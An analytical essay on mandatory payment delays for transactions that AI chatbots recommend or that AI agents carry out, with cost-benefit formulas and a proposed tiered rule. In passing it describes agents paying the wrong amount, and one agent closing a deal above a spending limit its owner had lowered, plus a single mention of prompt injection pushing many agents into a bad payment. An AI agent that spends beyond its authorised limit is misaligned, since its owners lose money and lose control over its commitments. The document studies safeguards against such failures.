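A relative or bank employee who objects to a payment has a good chance of being heard. But if they glance at it and say it looks fine, they can make a chatbot's bad advice more credible. If a wait depends on a second person, that person needs the recipient's details and a few minutes to check them.

People also don't seem to see a wait as a substitute for someone else's judgment. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), members of the public could cap the risk that another person took in a high-stakes decision. They didn't allow more risk when that person had a day to think than when that person decided on the spot.

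### When a day is too short

The limits of a short wait are clearest in long frauds. Victims of investment scams take about 18 months to report them, according to data that Frontier Economics cites, and a one-day wait covers a tiny part of that time.

An investment scam in Britain involves about four payments. If the victim is equally likely to realise the truth on any of 550 days (about 18 months), and each payment waits one day, the chance that the realisation comes during a wait is 4/550, or 0.7%. Ten-day waits would raise it to about 7%, but would also hold up every honest payment for ten days. The assumption is crude, since doubts cluster around particular events and some of the 18 months passes between realising and reporting, but no plausible correction would turn 0.7% into a large share.

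The events that make people doubt a payment often happen after they have made it. A victim of a fake trading platform, for example, typically learns the truth when trying to withdraw money, so delaying the first payment by a day also delays the discovery by a day. A waiting period gives the payer time to find information that already exists, such as a warning on a regulator's website, but it can't produce information that only the payment would reveal.

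Later payments are different because the payer can use the wait to test the platform. Someone who has already sent $2,000 and is about to send another $10,000 could try withdrawing the first sum. A refusal, or a sudden demand for a "release fee", would expose many frauds. But a successful withdrawal proves little, because fraudsters often allow small ones to build trust.

The emotion behind a romance scam doesn't fade in a day either, because the fraudster has built it up over weeks or months and renews it with every message. A delay long enough for the victim to calm down would have to outlast the relationship. But a delay can work if it gives someone else time to step in with specific evidence, as bank specialists and the FBI have done. It then needs to last as long as that person takes to notice the payment, find the evidence and get through to the victim.

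### Which errors a wait can catch

Bad payments fall into a fairly clear ranking when sorted by what the payer would have to discover. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested the same waiting period on all of these payments.

| Error | Chance that a silent one-day wait stops it | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends the wrong amount or pays twice | Good, if the owner sees an alert | Cancel the payment unless the owner approves it |
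| A caller frightens someone into an urgent payment | Fair to good, if the caller loses contact | A call to the real bank |
| A chatbot links to a fake shop | Low | A prompt to check the address in another source |
| A chatbot gives a false fact about an investment | Low | A second adviser who argues the other way |
| A genuine investment is too risky for the payer | Low | A talk with someone who knows their finances |
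| A long investment or romance scam | Very low | A person with specific evidence of fraud |

The agent's error comes first because the owner never wanted the payment and only has to read a number to notice the mistake. An hour may be enough if the owner is awake and has their phone. A full day mostly allows for times when they are asleep, on a flight or in a meeting.

Lawmakers usually have frightened payers in mind when they consider a cooling-off period, and the bargaining experiments give some support for using one in that case. Ten minutes away from the caller may help the payer more than 24 hours on the phone with them.

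In the other four cases, the payer wants to make the payment and will probably still want to the next day. A longer wait gives them more time to find out that they are wrong, but it doesn't give them any more reason to check.

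## When a delay is worth its cost

The case for compulsory delays has four premises:

1. Some payments that an AI recommends or makes are mistakes.
2. Payers can't undo some of those mistakes.
3. A wait would stop some of them.
4. The wait saves more than it costs.

A payment can pass every check and still be a mistake. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' transactions, points out that an agent can have valid authority, pay an honest merchant, get exactly what it ordered and still harm its user by ordering the wrong thing. One of its examples is a travel-booking agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. Most crypto and instant transfers can't be reversed, while card payments are much more likely to be reversible. Whether a delay would catch a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. A day's wait is far more likely to stop an agent from paying the wrong amount than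 to stop a romance scam.

The first three claims can be true while the fourth is false. "Some" could mean one payment in 50 or one in 50 million, and everyone who makes a sound payment has to wait too.

The premises also apply to a tip from a brother-in-law. AI mainly changes how quickly the payment can follow the idea.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The standard economic argument for waiting before an irreversible choice comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it for land that an owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it in the next period. If the owner will know more by then, preserving the land has an extra value, called option value, which a simple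 comparison of average benefits leaves out.

Paying is like developing the land, and holding on to the money is like preserving it. If v is what the payment turns out to be worth to the payer, and not paying is worth zero, then

option value = E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0)

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result if the payer learns v before choosing, and the second is the result if they have to choose now. Option value is never negative, because a payer who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway. The result doesn't require the payer to dislike risk.

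Suppose a $5,000 payment has a 99% chance of earning $100 and a 1% chance of losing everything. Paying now is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = $49 on average, so it beats not paying. If waiting a day always revealed a bad payment, the average would rise by $50 to $99, and that $50 is the option value of the wait. The option value would be $15 if the wait revealed only 30% of bad payments, and zero if it revealed none, however long it lasted.

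Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay can also do irreversible harm. Its example is climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows more warming. A borrower whose lender is about to sell their collateral has the same problem on a smaller scale.

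Option value explains why a payer might want to wait, but not why a law should make them. Someone who expects to learn something tomorrow can already choose to wait. A mandatory delay needs another justification, such as that the payer doesn't suspect a mistake, that a fraudster is rushing them, or that an AI agent will have paid before they hear about it. This argument for waiting also assumes that people use new information well, and a payer who spends the day asking the same chatbot for reassurance may not.

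### A test for one kind of payment

The following inequality puts the last two premises into numbers. A delay pays for itself if

p × q × (1 − r) × A > (1 − p) × c

- p is the chance that the payment is a mistake.
- q is the chance that the wait stops a mistaken payment.
- r is the share of the money that would come back anyway.
- A is the amount.
- c is the average cost of the wait to a sound payment, including the sound payments that people abandon.

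The left side is the average loss the wait prevents, and the right side is the average cost it imposes on sound payments. To calculate c, suppose the wait makes 1% of sound payers give up something worth $100 more to them than its price, which averages $1 per sound payment. If one in 200 pays a $40 late fee, that adds 20 cents, and 50 cents for everyone's annoyance brings c to $1.70. The table uses this c with a q of 30% and an A of $5,000. All the inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

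| Payment | p | r | Expected saving | Expected cost | Worth delaying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and irreversible | 1% | 0 | $15.00 | $1.68 | Yes |
| Risky but mostly recoverable | 1% | 90% | $1.50 | $1.68 | Not quite |
| Ordinary and irreversible | 0.01% | 0 | $0.15 | $1.70 | No |

Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to delay a payment. The third payment is as irreversible as the first, but it is so rarely a mistake that delaying it costs about 11 times what the delay saves.

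A delay helps only if people catch the mistake during it, so a high risk of error isn't enough to justify one. If 5% of transfers to a certain kind of investment site are mistakes but the delay stops only 2% of those, it prevents one loss in every 1,000 payments. It prevents just as many if an agent gets the amount wrong in only 0.2% of its transfers but the owner catches half of these errors.

The amount matters a lot. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest p at which a delay is worthwhile:

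p > c / (c + q × (1 − r) × A)

With the same c and q and no recovery, a $5,000 payment is worth delaying if more than about one in 880 such payments is a mistake. For a $50 payment, the share of mistakes would have to be more than one in ten.

Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong. One is r, which depends on whose losses count. When a British bank refunds a fraud victim out of its own funds, the loss moves from the victim to the bank. A regulator that cares about both should count only money recovered from the fraudster, so a delay can be worth more to the country than to a customer who expects a refund.

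The other is q, which should include only mistakes that a quicker check would miss. If a confirmation screen already stops 25% of mistakes and adding a delay raises this to 30%, the delay saves $2.50 in the first row, not $15. Likewise, if waiting three days instead of one raised the share stopped from 30% to 33%, the two extra days would save only another $1.50 per payment.

Nobody has measured p or q for payments made on AI advice, so the test can't yet show whether a general delay is worthwhile. It is more useful for ruling out bad rules, such as a 24-hour wait on $50 payments.

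### Freedom, urgency and prices

Many adults would resent having to wait a day to spend their own money. Wright and Ginsburg, in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, criticise regulation that tries to correct people's irrational choices, partly because of its effect on liberty. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, defend a limited version they call asymmetric paternalism, meaning rules that greatly help people who make errors and place little burden on everyone else. A short wait on large, risky payments could fit that description, but a wait on every payment would place too much burden on people who aren't making errors.

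Governments already impose waits on decisions more personal than payments. *Paternalism and Deliberation* mentions marriage, divorce, adoption, sterilisation and abortion in various jurisdictions, and describes such laws as separating the choice from the act. These precedents show that a wait can leave the final choice to the individual, but not that it is harmless, since it only burdens someone whose mind is made up.

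The objection is much weaker when an agent starts the payment. An owner who told an agent to find a good return on some savings has not chosen the address it is about to pay, so a delay gives them a chance to decide. The objection deserves more weight when people choose the payment themselves, and one compromise is to let them switch the delay off in advance, with the change taking effect only after the usual wait. A fraudster could still talk a victim into switching it off, but would have to keep the victim convinced throughout that wait.

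Urgent payments are a problem because the average cost of a delay, c, can hide a few very large losses. If one sound payment in 1,000 misses a deadline and the payer loses $2,000, that alone adds $2 to c, more than doubling it.

Exempting certain kinds of recipient is safer than exempting any payment the customer calls urgent, because fraudsters could exploit an exemption for urgency. The rule could let through repayments of an existing loan, taxes, and rent to a landlord the customer has paid before. India's draft "stop switch", which would let customers block outgoing payments, has a similar exception for recurring payments and certain bank debits, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly*. Some honest people would still lose out. A tenant who must pay a deposit to a new landlord by five o'clock might lose the flat because of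 the delay, since the payment looks exactly like one made by the victim of a rental scam.

A delay matters when a customer sends money to someone else's address. Trades between well-known assets inside one exchange don't need one, because the customer still owns the proceeds and can trade back at the current price. Where a trade is delayed, filling the order at the market price after the wait makes price movements less of an obstacle, because the customer can't lock in a price and then cancel if the market moves against them. However, a person trying to sell a collapsing token could lose a lot during the wait.

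### Payments that move to another service

Delaying one type of payment can lead people to use another from which money is harder to recover. Suppose victims make 100 mistaken bank transfers of $1,000 each and would normally recover half the money, so they lose $50,000. A compulsory wait stops 20 of the payments. If the other 80 remain bank transfers, the loss falls to $40,000. But if 40 of them move to stablecoins and none of that money is recovered, the loss rises to 40 × $500 + 40 × $1,000 = $60,000. In this example, the wait increases losses if more than 20 payments move.

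A delay is harder to avoid when it applies to the least reversible step. If exchanges had to delay withdrawals to new addresses, a victim who left their bank for an exchange would still have to wait. Exchanges abroad might ignore the rule, and people who hold their own keys can send crypto without any company's help. The rule would therefore protect people who buy crypto through regulated companies, including many first-time buyers, better than it would protect experienced users.

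### Should the delay depend on AI?

Banks often can't tell whether AI was involved in a payment, so a rule aimed at AI mistakes would be hard to limit to those cases. If someone reads a chatbot's answer and types the account number into their banking app, the payment carries no trace of the advice. An AI agent is easier to detect if it has its own credentials, but it may look like the customer if it uses the customer's password.

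| Trigger | Can the provider see it? | What it misses | Sound payments it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Only if an agent identifies itself | Payments people make by hand on a chatbot's advice | An agent's weekly grocery order |
| Large amount | Yes | A series of small payments | The purchase of a car |
| New recipient | Yes, within its own records | Later payments to the same fraudster | The first rent payment |
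| Irreversible rail | Yes | Losses on cards that a chargeback doesn't cover | Every routine crypto transfer |

Delaying payments only when an AI is involved would also encourage people to hide its involvement. If declared agents had to wait a day and undeclared ones didn't, people would give their agents their ordinary passwords, which is more dangerous than declaring them.

PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the British regulator's planned framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The framework could help banks recognise an agent, but it wouldn't show them that a customer had asked a chatbot for advice.

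The other three triggers work best together, because a large first payment on an irreversible rail is much more worrying than a payment with only one of these features. They also fit the way some researchers rank agents' risks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, starting with reading data, and labels moving funds irreversible. What the software can do with money matters more than how independent it is. Judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

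AI use is still relevant to what happens when the wait ends, since an agent's owner may not know about the payment.

### Clearance periods for agents' deals

The closest published proposal is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. It examines shared marketplaces where agents from several organisations trade under common rules. One danger is that an agent commits its company to a deal that nobody there authorised. By the time anyone notices, the other side may have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors.

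One remedy is a "clearance period", a cooling-off period before a transaction clears, during which the people responsible can step in. In this report's terms, it is an execution delay. The marketplace would build it into its own systems, so it would cover every participant's agents, including those of less careful companies.

The framework illustrates the problem with a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which lasts several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. With a clearance period, the manager could have cancelled the deal.

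A delay suits this case in some ways, because the error is a number, the manager already knows the right one, and one more day hardly matters after several days of negotiation. But if the agent's software checked the limit again just before committing, it would block the deal without making anyone wait. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before the final deal, and more generally that both agents state the terms in a structured form that their owners can review before the agents commit. A clearance period is then a backup for mistakes that these checks miss.

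The proposal doesn't specify how long the period should be or which transactions it should cover, and Reid and colleagues say their framework includes no policy recommendations. The seller would also bear part of the cost, because it would have to reserve the servers for a buyer who might cancel. That cost is reasonable for a $20,000 order but not for agents that buy data a cent at a time.

Reid and colleagues also list mandatory transaction delays for a different purpose. If thousands of shopping agents see the same small price cut, they may all switch suppliers at once, push up the new supplier's price and then switch again. Delays would slow this cycle and give suppliers and regulators time to respond. These benefits could justify a delay even if every individual payment were sensible, so the cost test above doesn't capture them.

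### Limits, insurance and voluntary delays

Spending limits are usually a better first protection for an agent than a delay. A limit of $50 a day works while the owner is asleep, doesn't depend on anyone spotting the mistake and doesn't slow payments below it. For a company with many agents, individual limits may not be enough. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes tracking a fleet's total irreversible exposure, because one prompt injection or price alert can make many agents take the same bad action. If 50 agents can each spend $1,000, a single fake invoice could cost $50,000, but a shared budget could cap the loss at $5,000.

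Limits help less when the payer wants to make a large payment. A better confirmation might help there, such as one that shows when the recipient's website first appeared. It takes a few seconds and can catch many of the errors a delay would, so it makes sense to try it first. A delay adds protection when the payer needs time to check a claim or reach another person.

Insurance pays for mistakes but doesn't prevent them. For the risky, irreversible payment in the table, the average loss is 1% of $5,000, so full cover would cost at least $50 per payment before the insurer's expenses. A delay that stopped 30% of the mistakes would reduce that minimum to $35, so an insurer might offer a discount to customers who accept one. *RAILS* describes arrangements in which a provider puts up collateral and pays claims after certain failures, but notes that a separate mechanism has to determine whether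 the failure happened. It is easy to check whether an agent paid twice, but hard to decide whether a disappointing holiday counts as the agent's failure.

Provider liability would compensate more people, and it works for customers who would never change a setting. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), an editorial on India's draft rules, argues that banks must remain responsible for preventing fraud and compensating victims even if customers get more controls. But provider liability would not cover people who run free software and pay from their own wallets.

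Voluntary delays avoid the objection about freedom, and some people would probably choose them. The OECD cites a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake. The cost of committing now, without another year to learn more, came to over 75% of what they would pay on average. The answers were hypothetical and had nothing to do with fraud, but they suggest that people can value time to learn. People who already trust the chatbot completely probably wouldn't.

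India's central bank moved towards voluntary controls when it left the compulsory one-hour wait out of its November draft. Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit among the bank's options on 1 December, but that probably refers to the April discussion paper.

One compromise would be to give new wallets and bank accounts a default delay that customers can remove. This would protect people who never look at the settings and still let experienced traders avoid the wait.

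### A tiered rule

The cost test can suggest the payment sizes at which a rule's tiers should start. Suppose 1% of irreversible payments to new recipients are mistakes. If a one-hour wait stops 20% of those mistakes and costs everyone else 40 cents per payment, it breaks even for payments of about $200. If extending the wait to a day stops another 10% of the mistakes and costs everyone else a further $1.30, the extension breaks even at about $1,300. Regulators would need to replace these invented figures with measured ones.

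| Payment | Wait |
|---|---|
| By card, with chargeback rights | None |
| Irreversible, to someone first paid more than 30 days ago | None, but the payer gets an alert |
| Irreversible, to new recipients, up to $200 a day in total | None, but the payer gets an alert |
| Irreversible, to new recipients, from $200 to $1,300 a day | One hour |
| Irreversible, to new recipients, above $1,300 a day | 24 hours, extended to the next working day if necessary |

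Daily totals stop people from avoiding the wait by splitting a payment. Under the 30-day condition, a $50 test payment on Monday doesn't exempt a $5,000 payment on Wednesday from the wait. An unlimited token approval would fall in the top tier, because the spender could take the customer's entire balance of that token. Loan repayments would be exempt, as would transfers to the customer's own account at an exchange that applies the same rule to withdrawals.

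When a wait starts, the provider would show the payer the amount, the recipient and any official warning about them. A payment that a person ordered would go through when the wait ended unless they cancelled it, but one that an agent ordered with its own credentials would lapse unless the agent's owner approved it.

When an agent buys $120 running shoes by card from an unfamiliar shop, the rule adds no wait. If the shop turns out to be fake, the buyer can dispute the charge. A delay would save an expected 1.2 cents only per purchase if 1% of such purchases are mistakes, the delay would stop 10% of those, and chargebacks return 90% of the money.

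Suppose a person follows a chatbot's tip and withdraws $5,000 in stablecoins from an exchange to a lending platform they have never paid before. The exchange holds the withdrawal for 24 hours. If 5% of such payments are mistakes and the wait stops 10% of those, the expected saving is $25 per payment, which would justify a fairly annoying delay. If the platform is on a regulator's warning list, the exchange can warn the payer before the money leaves. If the platform is honest but badly run, checks may find nothing wrong, and the payer will probably send the $5,000 a day later.
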